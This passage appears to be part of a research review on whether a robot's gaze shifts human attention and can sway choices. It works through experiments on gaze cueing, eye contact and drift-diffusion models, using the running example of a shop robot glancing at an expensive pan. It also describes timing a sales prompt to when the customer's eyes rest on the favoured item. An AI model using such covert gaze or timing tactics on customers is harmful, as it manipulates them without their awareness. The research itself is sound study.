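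They also ran the experiment with arrows, but it's not clear that a robot's glance would be harder to resist than a lit arrow above the expensive pan. Students were not reliably faster at the place the arrow pointed to. At 600 milliseconds, they were 2 milliseconds slower there than at the baseline places, whereas with gaze they were 11 milliseconds faster. But at 105 milliseconds the gains were similar, at 8 milliseconds for arrows and 12 for gaze. A later counter-predictive experiment by Tipples (2008) also found much the same effect for both.

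### When people already know where the target will be

Counter-predictive experiments have a weakness, because people must work out where the eyes are pointing to predict where the target will probably appear. Dalmaso, Galfano and Castelli (2023), in *Testing the effects of gaze distractors with invariant spatial direction on attention*, point out that this gives people no motive to suppress the gaze. Someone who could ignore the eyes altogether might do better.

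Galfano and colleagues (2012) dealt with this by showing people a word from which they knew for certain where the target would appear, and only then showing the face. The eyes gave them no further useful information, but they still responded faster when the face looked toward the target, even when the target stayed on the same side for a whole block of trials.

Dalmaso, Galfano and Castelli also wanted to know whether people stop responding to a gaze that always points the same way. In half of their trials, the direction varied at random. In the other half, the face looked left throughout one block and right throughout another, for 64 trials in a row with photographs and 72 with drawings. In two of the four experiments, a word also told people in advance exactly where the target would be. These were the results, averaged over both kinds of block:

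| Face | Word gave the target's place? | People | Gaze-cueing effect (milliseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph | No | 80 | 12 |
| Photograph | Yes | 80 | 15 |
| Drawing | No | 30 | 7 |
| Drawing | Yes | 30 | 10 |

The effect was not reliably smaller in any experiment when the gaze always pointed the same way. The faces in the photographs first looked at the viewer and then to the side, so their eyes appeared to move, which can strengthen the effect. But the effect also persisted with the drawings, which started with blank eyes.

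It's less clear how much people used the word. If they had moved their attention to the right place in advance, they should have responded much faster than people who had no word. With photographs, they were only about 10 milliseconds faster on average, and with drawings they were about 26 milliseconds slower. The comparison is rough, because these were different groups of people and one of the drawing experiments took place in a laboratory and the other online. But many people may have read the word and then waited for the target. In that case, the gaze would have pulled attention that was free to move, rather than attention they were trying to hold in place.

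The habituation test also has limits. It lasted a few minutes, whereas a regular customer might see the robot every week for a year. Dalmaso and colleagues compared whole blocks, so they could have missed a decline toward the end of a block. A customer who has seen the robot glance at the same pan a few times probably still responds to the glance, but these results don't show what would happen after months.

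### Doing something else at the same time

An automatic process should need little mental effort, so it should continue when people are busy with something else. As Dalmaso and colleagues recount, Law and colleagues (2010) had people do a gaze-cueing task while a second verbal or spatial task used some of their working memory. Gaze shifted their attention about as much as when they did the gaze-cueing task alone. But when Bobak and Langton (2015) gave people a more demanding second task, gaze had a weaker effect. So following a gaze seems to take some mental capacity, though not much.

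A hard mental task may leave people too preoccupied to take in where the face is looking, but gaze had a larger effect when Gregory and Jackson used crowded displays. So a customer comparing twenty pans might be easier to steer than one adding up prices.

### How far the shift is involuntary

The shift of attention is most clearly involuntary at the start. When people have a reason to attend elsewhere, a gaze has a detectable effect on their attention if the target appears about 100 to 600 milliseconds after the gaze cue, although Driver and colleagues found no effect at the shortest interval. From about 600 milliseconds, people can also attend where they want to, and by 1,200 the effect of the gaze is hard to detect. Choosing a pan takes much longer, so a customer who knows what the robot is doing has plenty of time to look at the cheap pan, even if they can't help noticing the expensive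 one first.

Knowing that a gaze is useless or misleading therefore doesn't prevent the first shift of attention, but it does help people correct it. The students had this knowledge on every trial, and clear instructions about what to do instead. They didn't get a warning like one a shop might post, explaining that people's attention tends to follow the robot's eyes. Such a sign might make customers more careful, but it seems unlikely to stop the first shift, since explicit instructions to attend elsewhere didn't. Customers who trust the robot also have no reason to correct the shift.

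Driver and colleagues suspected that covert shifts of attention may be harder to stop than eye movements, since adults can easily keep their eyes from following someone else's. But that control isn't perfect. In the experiment with masked and visible faces, students looked in the wrong direction about 5 percentage points more often when a visible face looked that way. The students were already preparing to move their eyes, however, and a customer listening to a robot may not be.

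An involuntary response can be learned. Driver and colleagues suggest that their students may have followed the gaze because about 20 years of experience had taught them that people often look at interesting things, and an hour of misleading trials was too short to unlearn this. But they also cite an experiment by Hood, Willen and Driver (1998) in which three-month-old babies already turned faster toward something when a face on a screen had just looked that way. If the response does come from experience with human eyes, a robot might trigger it less strongly, depending on how closely its eyes resemble ours.

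## Whether a robot's gaze shifts attention

In an early test, *Robot gaze does not reflexively cue human attention*, Admoni, Bank and colleagues (2011) timed how quickly people identified a target after one of five cues: a photographed human face, a line drawing of a face, an arrow, or the gaze of one of two robots. The robots were Zeno, which looks a lot like a person, and Keepon, a very simple creature. People could tell which way all five cues pointed. The faces and the arrow shifted their attention, but neither robot's gaze did.

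Admoni and Scassellati (2012), in *Robot gaze is different from human gaze*, concluded that people process the two kinds of gaze differently at a low, reflexive level, even though they respond to robots socially in other ways. If so, the shop's plan would fail at the first step, because the customer would understand where the robot was looking but would have to decide to look there too.

The result is weak, however. Chevalier, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2019), in *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots*, point out that the experiment had only eight cued trials. If single responses varied by about 120 milliseconds, as they did in Lorenzoni and Dalmaso's study, one person's average over eight trials would typically be off by about 40 milliseconds, three times the usual gaze-cueing effect. Averaging over many people reduces that error, but the experiment could still have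 missed an effect of ordinary size.

Onnasch, Kostadinova and Schweidler (2022), in *Humans Can't Resist Robot Eyes*, add that the advantage of a correct cue did not reliably differ between the five cues. So Admoni and colleagues detected an effect for faces and none for robots, but no difference between the two.

### A robot and a man turning their heads

Chaminade and Okka (2013) got the opposite result with Nao, a small humanoid robot, in *Comparing the effect of humanoid and human face for the spatial orientation*. They showed people pictures of Nao and of a man, each from the chest up. The figure first faced forward, then appeared with its head turned 40 degrees to one side. After 300 milliseconds, an asterisk appeared on the left or right, and people pressed a single button. The head turn did not predict which side the asterisk would appear on, and people knew that.

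The first experiment had 14 participants. A second, also with 14 people (four of them from the first), used the same pictures with the eyes blacked out. A third, with 24 new people, sometimes swapped the man for the robot, or vice versa, just before the head turned. The table gives average response times in milliseconds, excluding trials with a swap.

| Experiment | Who turned | Toward target | Away from target | Effect |
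| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eyes visible | Man | 304 | 310 | 6 |
| Eyes visible | Nao | 310 | 320 | 10 |
| Eyes blacked out | Man | 322 | 332 | 10 |
| Eyes blacked out | Nao | 326 | 347 | 21 |
| Third experiment | Man | 347 | 355 | 8 |
| Third experiment | Nao | 352 | 359 | 7 |

The effect of the head turn did not reliably differ between the robot and the man. The groups were small, and the main analysis treats about 8,000 single responses from 24 people as its evidence, which may make the results look more certain than they are. But the robot's head turn did as well as the man's in all three experiments, which would be odd if it had no effect at all.

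In the first two experiments, people took about 8 milliseconds longer to respond when the picture showed Nao, whichever way its head pointed. Chaminade and Okka think the unfamiliar robot briefly held people's attention before they could turn to the target. Li, Florendo and colleagues (2015), in *Robot Form and Motion Influences Social Attention*, also found both effects when they showed people images or videos of agents that differed in how human they looked and moved. Every agent's head turn directed attention to the side, but an agent's appearance affected how quickly people could turn their attention away from it. A strange-looking robot in a shop might therefore draw some attention away from the pans, even while its head directs attention toward them.

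Drawn robot eyes seem to shift attention too. Onnasch and colleagues ran an online experiment with 184 people, using photographed human eyes, arrows and two abstract designs of robot eyes as cues. Each cue pointed to one of eight places in a drawing of a workspace, and 420 milliseconds later a letter appeared. On average, people took 620 milliseconds to respond when the cue had pointed to the letter's location and 824 when it had pointed elsewhere.

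That difference of about 200 milliseconds is much larger than the others here, but it doesn't measure reflexive shifts, because the cue was right 80% of the time and people had a good reason to follow it. Despite the paper's title, nobody had to try to resist the robot eyes. The comparison between cues is more useful. One robot design, which looked like a crosshair, had a reliably larger effect than the photographed human eyes. Onnasch and colleagues suspect that this was because the human eyes were smaller and had less contrast. Whether people saw one eye or two made no reliable difference.

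In a later laboratory experiment on eye design, 39 people responded to several kinds of eyes on a screen while a camera tracked their own eyes. All the designs directed attention, and people's hand and eye responses were fastest for robot eyes modelled loosely on human ones. This suggests that on a robot with a screen for a face, simple, clear eyes may direct attention at least as well as realistic ones.

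### Turning the eyes or the whole head

Many robots can't glance as people do. Movable eyes need motors that fit inside the head and are powerful enough for quick movements, which makes the robot more expensive and more fragile. Admoni and Scassellati (2017) note in *Social Eye Gaze in Human-Robot Interaction* that Keepon and Nao have fixed eyes for this reason and must turn their heads to look at something.

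The early experiment most likely failed because eight cued trials were too few. Fixed eyes don't explain the failure, since Nao and Keepon both have them and only Nao shifted attention. People don't need to see the eyes either, because the head turn worked when Chaminade and Okka blacked them out. A lack of movement isn't a good explanation, because both Nao and the man shifted attention in still pictures.

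Studies with real people suggest that a head turn can be a strong cue. Chevalier and colleagues describe an experiment by Cole, Smith and Atkinson (2015) in which a person in the room turned their head, and the gaze-cueing effect was about three times as large as with standard pictures on a screen. In an experiment by Lachat and colleagues (2012), a live person moved only their eyes, and the effect was 11 milliseconds. So the weak effect (6 milliseconds) of photographed head turns in Großekathöfer's analysis may not apply to a robot that turns its head in front of a customer.

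But the direction of a head shows only roughly where someone is looking. Admoni and Scassellati cite evidence that a robot can't tell where a person is looking from head direction alone, and people may have the same difficulty with robots. In the shop, the two pans stand side by side. If customers can't tell which one the robot's head is pointing at, the robot may draw their attention to the shelf without favouring the expensive pan.

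A recent virtual reality experiment shows how a robot could shift people's attention. In *Task-irrelevant human and robot head movements bias gaze in humans*, Schmitz, Miksch and Einhäuser (2026) asked 16 people to walk behind a robot or human figure through corridors with ten posters on each wall. In half the corridors, the figure turned its head toward three of the posters. Nobody told the participants to look at the posters or to watch where the figure was looking.

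When the robot looked at three posters on the right, people spent 10 percentage points more of their time looking right than left. When all three were on the left, they spent 7 points more looking left. The human figure had a similar effect, with differences of 6 and 9 points. People looked more in the general direction of the favoured side, but not reliably more at the posters there.

Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference between robot and human, or a small effect on looking at the posters. The experiment does show people following a robot's head movements when their task gave them no reason to, but it measured overt attention over a whole walk, so it doesn't test reflexive shifts.

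### Human likeness and belief in a mind

People may follow a gaze partly because it shows what someone else has in mind. If so, a robot's gaze should shift attention more when the robot looks human or when people believe a person controls it.

Chevalier and colleagues describe two studies that used the same robot face. In the first, Wiese and colleagues (2012) showed people a human face and a robot face whose gaze did not predict where a target would appear. Both faces shifted attention, but the robot's did so less. In the follow-up, the robot's effect depended on whether people thought a human or a program controlled it. This belief also changed the P1, an early electrical response in the brain's visual areas, which suggests that it influenced early processing of the target and not just how people chose to respond.

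Beliefs about what controlled the robot made no such difference when Wykowska, Kajopoulos and colleagues (2015) used a physical iCub, a humanoid research robot. The effect was about 13 milliseconds in 34 people, and it was the same size whether they thought a human or a program was in control. Using a physical robot is closer to the shop, where the robot stands in front of the customer. But this was only one small experiment, and it could have missed a moderate influence of belief. If the result is right, telling customers that the robot runs on software would do little to weaken the effect of its glance.

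The evidence on appearance is less clear. Martini, Buzzell and Wiese (2015), in *Agent appearance modulates mind attribution and social attention in human-robot interaction*, blended a robot face with a human one in different proportions. Thirty-five people responded to targets that usually appeared somewhere other than where the face looked, so following its gaze was unhelpful. The more human a face looked, the more of a mind people thought it had. But only the face that was 60% human drew their attention to where it looked, while the fully robotic and fully human faces did not.

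The result for the human face is puzzling, because Driver and colleagues found that a photographed woman's counter-predictive gaze still shifted attention, and Friesen and colleagues found the same with a drawing. If an ordinary human face has no effect in an experiment, we can't conclude much about robots when a robot face has no effect either. Chevalier and colleagues nevertheless use these results to suggest that robots for attention research should probably look moderately human. The results don't show that a shop could make its robot's gaze harmless by making the robot look more mechanical.

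People respond differently to robots and humans in some tasks. Chevalier and colleagues cite an experiment by Okumura and colleagues in which infants looked ahead to where a human was gazing, but not to where a robot was. *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* mentions an earlier experiment in which a human or robot figure on a screen directed people's attention with its hand. People looked at the robot's face more often, but followed the human's hand faster.

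The result with infants fits Driver and colleagues' suggestion that people learn to follow gaze from long experience with human eyes. Adults have also seen many cartoons, toys and emoticons, and may have learned from them to see a face in almost anything with two dots.

### Whether the glance is useful

Customers who have found a robot helpful might follow its glances more readily. *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a physical iCub robot and 49 people. Each person had a blue or yellow cube and saw two bars on a screen, both a mixture of blue and yellow. They had to put the cube in the container next to the bar with more of the cube's colour. Before they could move the cube, iCub turned its eyes and head toward one of the containers. It looked at the correct container 80% of the time for one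 group and 50% for the other.

In the hard trials, the bars differed by 1 or 4 percentage points. People with the accurate robot made errors on 16% of these trials when it looked the right way and 31% when it looked the wrong way. With the random robot, the figures were 20% and 22%. In the easy trials, where the colours differed by 5 or 8 points, people made errors on 3 to 5% of trials, wherever the robot looked.

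People relied on the robot when it had a good record and they were unsure, so it misled them when it was wrong. But they had more than four seconds to study the bars before the robot turned its head, and Perez-Osorio and colleagues say they can't tell whether its gaze shifted people's attention or served as advice. A customer choosing between two similar pans would also be unsure, and a robot that described them accurately would build up a good record. Its glance might then have the most influence on customers who trust it, though perhaps as a recommendation rather than by shifting their attention.

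Trusting or liking a robot may have little effect on the reflexive shift of attention its gaze causes. In one condition of another experiment, iCub usually looked at the object a participant had just chosen, and in the other it usually looked at the object they hadn't chosen. People preferred the robot when it followed their gaze, but this had little effect on how they responded to its gaze cues afterwards.

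A second experiment by Perez-Osorio and colleagues measured attention directly. One trial went like this:

1. A recorded voice mentions something to drink, doing the laundry, or the nice weather, while iCub looks at the participant.
2. A projector under the table colours two clear bottles, so that one stands for juice and the other for fabric softener.
3. iCub turns its eyes and head toward one of the bottles, which takes 1.2 seconds.
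4. A letter appears under one bottle and a # under the other.
5. The participant presses a key to report the letter. iCub then hands over a bottle.

The robot's gaze did not predict where the target would appear. Eye trackers showed that the 39 participants spent 92% of their looking time on the robot's face, so the task mostly measured covert attention, which shifts without eye movements. The gaze-cueing effect, which is how much faster people responded on the side the robot looked at, was 41 milliseconds when the robot looked at the bottle that fitted the request and 22 milliseconds when the voice had mentioned the weather. When the robot looked at the wrong bottle, the effect was −15 milliseconds, meaning that people were slightly faster on the side it had not looked at.

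Perez-Osorio and colleagues conclude that people follow a partner's gaze only when it suits the shared goal. But rearranging the response times suggests there may be a simpler explanation. The table omits the trials about the weather.

| Where the robot looked | Letter at the requested bottle | Letter at the other bottle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the letter's bottle | 424 | 463 |
| At the opposite bottle | 448 | 466 |

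On average, people were about 14 milliseconds faster at the bottle the robot had looked at, and about 28 milliseconds faster at the bottle that fitted the request. If these effects simply add, people should be 42 milliseconds faster at the bottle the robot looked at when it was the requested one, and 14 milliseconds slower when it was not. The experiment found almost exactly this. Hearing about a drink may have drawn attention to the juice, while the robot's gaze kept its ordinary strength.

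Perez-Osorio and colleagues have two replies to this. First, the robot's gaze sped up responses by 23 milliseconds at the requested bottle and made almost no difference at the other, which suggests that the request changed the gaze's effect. Second, they cite an earlier experiment in which an agent looked straight ahead, and people were not reliably faster at the object that fitted the situation. However, the difference between the two bottles is modest. The closest test of it that they report is whether the fit between gaze and request affected overall speed, and that result did not reach significance.

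This disagreement matters little for the shop. A customer who asks about frying pans has made both pans relevant, so a glance at the expensive one doesn't conflict with the request. A glance at a rice cooker might have less effect, so the robot could steer people most easily between things they are already considering.

### What eye contact changes

A robot that serves a customer will normally look at them before it looks at the shelf. *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing* (Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues, 2018) reviews what such eye contact does between people. Senju and Hasegawa (2005) found that people responded more slowly to a target at the side when a face on a screen looked straight at them than when it looked away or had its eyes closed. Eye contact therefore seems to hold attention on the face. But it may also strengthen the next cue, since Xu and colleagues (2018) found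 a larger gaze-cueing effect after a face visibly looked at the viewer than after it looked down.

Hietanen and colleagues (2016) found that eye contact with a real person in the room sped up responses, perhaps because it made people more alert. So eye contact can either speed up or slow down responses.

A forward-facing head may also hold attention without eye contact. In Chaminade and Okka's experiments, people were slower when the head stayed facing forward than when it turned, even if it turned the wrong way. This was still true when the eyes were blacked out.

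Kompatsiari and colleagues tested the role of eye contact with a physical iCub. The robot sat across a desk from the participant, between two screens. Cameras in its eyes let it find the participant's eyes and look at them. In the first experiment, a trial went as follows:

1. iCub has its eyes closed for two seconds, then opens them.
2. For two and a half seconds, it either looks into the participant's eyes or looks down at the table.
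3. It turns its head and eyes toward one of the screens. The head takes 400 milliseconds to get there.
4. One second after the turn began, a V or a T appears on one of the screens for 200 milliseconds.
5. The participant, who has to keep looking at the robot's face, presses a mouse button to report the letter.

In this experiment, the gaze was non-predictive. The second experiment used different people and a counter-predictive gaze, meaning that the letter appeared only 25% of the time on the screen the robot looked at. It also used a shorter cue-target interval, 500 milliseconds, to leave less time for deliberate control. Each analysis included 33 people. The table gives the gaze-cueing effects in milliseconds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

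| Gaze | Interval | After eye contact | After looking down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-predictive | 1,000 | 29.5 (15.2 to 43.8) | 6.2 (−9.8 to 22.1) |
| Counter-predictive | 500 | −4.7 (−15.4 to 6.0) | 9.2 (1.2 to 17.2) |

When the robot's gaze was uninformative, it had a detectable effect only after eye contact, but when it was usually misleading, the effect was detectable only without eye contact.

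Each half of this reversal is fairly modest by itself. The 6 milliseconds in the first row, for instance, is compatible with both no effect and the usual 13. But eye contact increased the effect by 23 milliseconds in the first experiment and reduced it by 14 in the second. The difference between those changes is 37 milliseconds, about three and a half times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

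Kompatsiari and colleagues explain the effect of eye contact through voluntary control. Without eye contact, the robot's gaze triggers a brief reflexive shift of attention that people do little to control. The shift is still detectable at 500 milliseconds but has faded by 1,000. Eye contact makes people more engaged, and they respond more strategically. They follow the gaze when doing so has no downside, which makes the effect larger or longer-lasting, and they suppress the shift when the gaze usually misleads them.

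On this view, eye contact makes people's response to the robot's gaze depend more on what suits them, rather than simply making the gaze harder to resist. People would be exerting that control surprisingly quickly, since the robot's head reached its final position only 100 milliseconds before the letter appeared. By comparison, in Friesen and colleagues' counter-predictive experiment, people were still 11 milliseconds faster at the gazed-at place after 600 milliseconds.

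However, the two experiments differed in timing as well as in how often the gaze was right, so the reversal could have occurred without any voluntary control. If eye contact only delays the shift, by holding attention on the robot's face, attention would still be on the face at 500 milliseconds and would have moved by 1,000. Without eye contact, it would have moved by 500 and might have drifted back by 1,000.

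A study cited by Kompatsiari and colleagues also counts against the delay. It used a non-predictive gaze and an interval of 500 milliseconds, and the effect appeared both with and without eye contact, so eye contact doesn't always delay the shift beyond that point. This suggests that the effect disappeared after eye contact in the other experiment because the gaze had become misleading. The comparison is between different groups of people, but it supports some kind of control.

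It's less clear that people suppressed the shift. The letter could appear in only two places, as in Driver and colleagues' counter-predictive task, so people may have followed the gaze and also attended to the other screen. Friesen and colleagues told these possibilities apart by adding places where the target could appear, but none of the experiments described here did this with a physical robot that made eye contact. Either way, eye contact seems to have helped people use what they knew about the gaze.

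### Repeating the result and moving it into a shop

Later work supports some of this. Chevalier and colleagues describe another non-predictive experiment with a physical iCub in which the effect again appeared only after eye contact. People also looked at the robot's face for longer when it looked at them. When people saw iCub on a screen, its gaze shifted their attention with or without eye contact. Perez-Osorio and colleagues' bottle experiment also fits the eye-contact finding, though it wasn't designed to test it. Their robot looked at the participant early in each trial, and its gaze had an effect of 22 milliseconds in the weather trials even though the letter appeared at least 1.2 seconds after the robot began to turn.

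Several experiments have found that a physical robot's gaze shifts people's attention. Chevalier and colleagues list average effects of 13, 15 and 18 milliseconds from three studies with iCub, similar to the 13 milliseconds for pictures of human faces. Wiese, Weis and Lofaro also found the effect with a different robot, Meka. However, several of the iCub studies come from overlapping groups of researchers, and iCub has movable eyes and a childlike face that many shop robots lack.

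An ordinary customer who has just made eye contact with the robot is most like the people in Kompatsiari and colleagues' first experiment. The customer has no reason to distrust the robot's glance, which could pull their attention for a second or more. A customer who knows that the robot always favours the expensive pan is more like the people in the second experiment, and eye contact might make the glance easier for them to resist. A warning sign could therefore help more than the experiments with faces on screens suggested, if customers believed it and remembered it while talking to the robot.

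Asking customers how they felt about the robot wouldn't reveal much about its effect on their attention. In both of Kompatsiari and colleagues' experiments, people rated the robot as more engaging when it made eye contact (7.1 vs. 5.8 out of 10 in the first, and 6.1 vs. 5.7 in the second). But with eye contact, the gaze-cueing effect was larger in one experiment and smaller in the other, and people who felt more engaged didn't reliably show a larger effect.

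Even laboratory experiments with a physical robot differ greatly from ordinary conversation. Participants watch the robot turn its head a hundred times or more and are told to keep looking at its face. Chevalier and colleagues cite a study by Hayward and colleagues that compared a standard gaze-cueing task with a conversation in which a person glanced away five times. People followed gaze in both settings, but how strongly someone's attention shifted in the task did not reliably predict how often they followed the glances in conversation.

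## How a shift of attention can change what a person sees and chooses

Noticing the expensive pan 13 milliseconds sooner doesn't by itself make a customer more likely to buy it. Choosing a pan takes seconds, so the customer still has time to look at the cheap one.

The head start could matter if it has further effects. Once the customer's attention is on the expensive pan, they may keep looking at it, like it more because a face looked at it, or be looking at it when the robot asks them to decide. They may also miss something elsewhere. Psychologists have tested each of these possibilities, mostly with people and screens.

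### The attentional drift-diffusion model

People choosing between two snacks usually look back and forth before they decide. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed that the brain meanwhile keeps a noisy running tally of how much better one option seems than the other. In this kind of model, called a drift-diffusion model, the person chooses when the tally has moved far enough in either direction. Krajbich and colleagues added the assumption that an option counts for less while the person isn't looking at it.

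For the two pans, the tally starts at 0. The customer chooses the expensive pan if it reaches +1 and the cheap one if it reaches −1. Every millisecond, it changes by one of these amounts:

looking at the expensive pan: d × (E − θ × C) + noise

looking at the cheap pan: d × (θ × E − C) + noise

E and C are how much the customer likes the expensive and cheap pans, all things considered, and d sets the speed. θ (theta) is the weight given to the pan they aren't looking at. If θ is 1, it makes no difference where they look, and if it is 0, they ignore the other pan completely.

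To test the model, 39 hungry students rated 70 snacks on a scale from −10 to 10. They then made 100 choices between pairs of snacks they had rated zero or higher, while a camera tracked their eyes. At the end, they ate a snack they had chosen. The values that best fitted half of the choices were d = 0.0002 per millisecond, θ = 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per millisecond. In the model, a snack therefore kept only 30% of its value while a student looked at the other one. When Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to each student separately, θ averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39.

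The model also accurately predicted the other half of the choices. For example, it showed that students would tend to choose the snack they had looked at longer, and the one they had looked at last.

### One extra look of 300 milliseconds

Suppose a customer likes both pans equally and would rate each of them 5. Each millisecond spent looking at the expensive pan moves the tally toward it by an average of

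0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 5) = 0.0007

If the robot's glance leads to one extra look of 300 milliseconds, the tally moves 300 × 0.0007 = 0.21 toward the expensive pan. If the customer otherwise divides their looking equally, the tally is then about as likely to drift one way as the other, so its average finishing point is still about 0.21. It can finish only at +1, with probability p, or at −1, with probability 1 − p. The average finishing point is therefore 2p − 1, which gives

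2p − 1 = 0.21, so p ≈ 0.6

The extra look raises the chance of choosing the expensive pan from 50% to about 60%. The gain would be larger if the customer liked both pans more. If they rated both pans 10, the same look would raise the chance to about 71%.

The extra look has less effect when the customer prefers one of the pans. If they rate the cheap pan 7 and the expensive one 5, the extra look raises the chance that they choose the expensive pan from about 21% to 29% in the model. Some customers would then choose the pan they like less, but most would still choose the one they prefer.

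We can't put the 13 milliseconds of the gaze-cueing effect into this formula, because a difference in reaction time doesn't measure how long someone looks. After the same head start, a customer might look at the pan for two seconds or not at all. A better figure is the extra eighth of a second that viewers spent looking at the gazed-at object in Großekathöfer's everyday scenes. In the model, that much extra looking would raise the chance from 50% to about 54%. However, those viewers had ten seconds to look around and weren't choosing anything.

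### Whether the eyes lead the choice or follow it

The calculation assumes that looking at a pan helps cause a person to choose it. But people may also look longer at what they already want, and Krajbich and colleagues acknowledged that their data alone couldn't establish that looking influences choice.

Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested two further predictions of the model on data from several snack experiments, including the original one. In the model, looking at an option multiplies its value, so the last look should be more closely tied to the choice when people like both snacks a lot. In the four usable datasets, the tie either didn't reliably change or got weaker. The model also predicts that when people choose the snack they rated lower, they will have looked at it for unusually long, because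 the extra looking has to offset the lower rating. Data from six studies showed no sign of this.

They then tried a model in which looking has no influence on the choice. In this model, people decide first, and their eyes go to the chosen snack while they are preparing to press the key. This explains why people usually choose the snack they looked at last, and it fits the finding that their eyes kept moving to the chosen snack for a moment after they had pressed the key.

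But this model doesn't explain everything either. When students looked two or three times before choosing, a longer first look made them more likely to choose the snack they had looked at first, which is hard to explain if the eyes only follow a decision. A combination of the two models didn't fully fit the data. Some evidence from the brain also suggests that looking plays a part during the decision. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* found that looking at an option amplified signals of its accumulated value.

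So looking probably has some influence, but less than the original model implies, and the 60% in the example is likely too high.

### When experimenters control the looking

To find out how much looking matters, researchers have to control it. Krajbich and colleagues cite an earlier set of experiments that did this. In the first, 60 people saw pictures of two snacks in turn, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. After six rounds, a total of 5.4 seconds for one snack and 1.8 for the other, they chose one to eat.

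People chose the snack they had seen for longer about 54% of the time, which was not quite statistically significant. In later experiments, they chose the longer-shown item about 56% of the time for other foods they didn't dislike and 55% of the time for art posters, and both results were significant. With foods they found unpleasant, the effect reversed, and they chose the longer-shown one only about 46% of the time.

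The reversal suggests that looking at an option strengthens whatever people already feel about it, as the drift-diffusion model predicts when values are negative. If so, a robot that drew attention to an ugly pan might put customers off it.

The size of the effect fits the model much less well. With the fitted values, people who look at one of two moderately appealing snacks three times as long as the other should choose it roughly 80% of the time. In these experiments, people saw one snack for 3.6 seconds longer, twelve times the extra looking time in the example, but this shifted their choices by only about 4 percentage points.

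Other experiments have found effects of about the same size. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022) pooled studies in which experimenters influenced how people looked at two options. The table shows how often people chose the option the experimenters favoured.

| What the experimenters controlled | Chose the favoured option | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
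| Total viewing time | 54.1% | 52.3 to 56.0 |
| Which option people looked at last | 53.2% | 51.8 to 54.7 |
| Which option people looked at first | 50.7% | 49.7 to 51.6 |

The meta-analysis also found signs of slight publication bias, so the true effects may be a little smaller.

The last row is unfavorable for the shop because a gaze most reliably changes where attention goes first. In Großekathöfer's study, for instance, viewers looked at the gazed-at object sooner, but not for much longer. If the robot's glance changes only the first look, it would probably have little effect on a choice between two pans.

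Some evidence suggests that the first look matters more than this. In four experiments, people searched for a target that appeared more often on one side of the screen. When they later chose between items, they tended to look at that side first, and this made them more likely to choose what was there. The first look may also matter more on a crowded shelf. With two options, people nearly always see both, but a customer facing twenty pans may consider only the first five.

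The effect of the robot's glance would also depend on whether shoppers can see both items at once. *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases* reports an experiment with 50 adults in which looking at an item influenced choices about half as much when both items stayed visible as when people could see only the one they were looking at. Two pans side by side on a shelf are both visible, so looking at one would probably have the smaller influence.

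Mormann, Navalpakkam and colleagues, in *Relative Visual Saliency Differences Induce Sizable Bias in Consumer Choice*, found that when people had to choose food very quickly, their choices depended more on how eye-catching an item was than on how much they liked it. The bias grew when people had something else on their minds, and was particularly strong when they had no strong preference. A robot's glance may not work like bright packaging, but customers are probably easiest to steer when they are in a hurry and don't mind which product they get.

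If a robot's glance affected choices as much as controlling total viewing time does, the shop would sell the more expensive pan to about four more of every 100 customers undecided between the two. The increase would probably be smaller, because a glance gives the robot much less control over how long the customer looks.

### Choosing the moment to ask

A robot that tracks a customer's eyes might influence what the customer chooses without shifting their attention. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, asked people moral questions with two possible answers. Software picked one answer at random as the target, tracked the person's eyes, and prompted them to decide once they had looked at the target for long enough.

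People chose the target more often than the other answer. According to Scientific American's *Blind Justice*, interviews afterwards indicated that they weren't aware of any link between their eyes and the timing of the prompt. The article adds that the researchers suggested a system could track shoppers' gaze in real time to bias what they buy.

People waver while they deliberate, and the software may have stopped them when the target was ahead, without changing what they thought about the question. In the drift-diffusion model, this is like asking for a decision while the tally of evidence happens to be above zero, when it might have swung back with more time.

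Newell and Le Pelley (2018) ran an adjusted version of the experiment and found the bias for some perceptual judgments but not for moral ones. They suspected that the original analysis was flawed because it excluded trials that timed out, which happened when people didn't look at the answers for long enough within three seconds. Someone who firmly prefers the other answer may never look at the target for long, so excluding these trials mostly removes choices against the target. Suppose the timing has no effect and people choose the target in 50 of 100 trials, but 10 of the other 50 time out. Excluding those 10 raises the target's share to 50 of 90, or 56%.

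A later paper, *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, repeated the experiments with adjusted questions and used a drift-diffusion simulation to explain how the timing could bias a moral choice. The effect on moral decisions is still in doubt, but timing does seem to bias simpler choices. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017) also found that manipulating attention biased perceptual judgments, and the meta-analysis found that the last look had a small but reliable effect on preferences.

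In the shop, the robot could wait until the customer was looking at the expensive pan and then ask, "Shall I wrap that one for you?" It could also glance at the pan first to draw the customer's eyes to it. But the customer can say that they are still thinking, which the people in the laboratory could not do.

### Liking what a face has looked at

A gaze might also change how much people like an object, regardless of how long they look at it. In *Gaze cuing and affective judgments of objects*, Bayliss, Paul and colleagues (2006) had 24 people sort pictures of household objects into kitchen and garage items. The researchers told them to ignore a face in the centre of the screen, which looked left or right half a second before each object appeared. Each object came in two colours, so a person might see a red kettle that the faces always looked at and a blue one that they always looked away from.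 After seeing every object five times, people sorted them once more and rated each from 1 to 9.

Participants liked the gazed-at objects slightly more, by 0.15 points on average, and 22 of the 24 showed this preference. When asked afterwards what had influenced their ratings, they mentioned colour, familiarity and usefulness, but never the gaze. The experimenters then repeated the experiment with 24 other people and an arrow instead of a face. The arrow shifted attention at least as well but had no effect on liking.

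*A closer look at the size of the gaze-liking effect* (Tipples and Pecchinenda, 2018) is a preregistered replication of the face experiment with 98 people and the original pictures. The table gives the gaze-cueing effect in milliseconds, and the values for the original experiments come from the rounds before the ratings.

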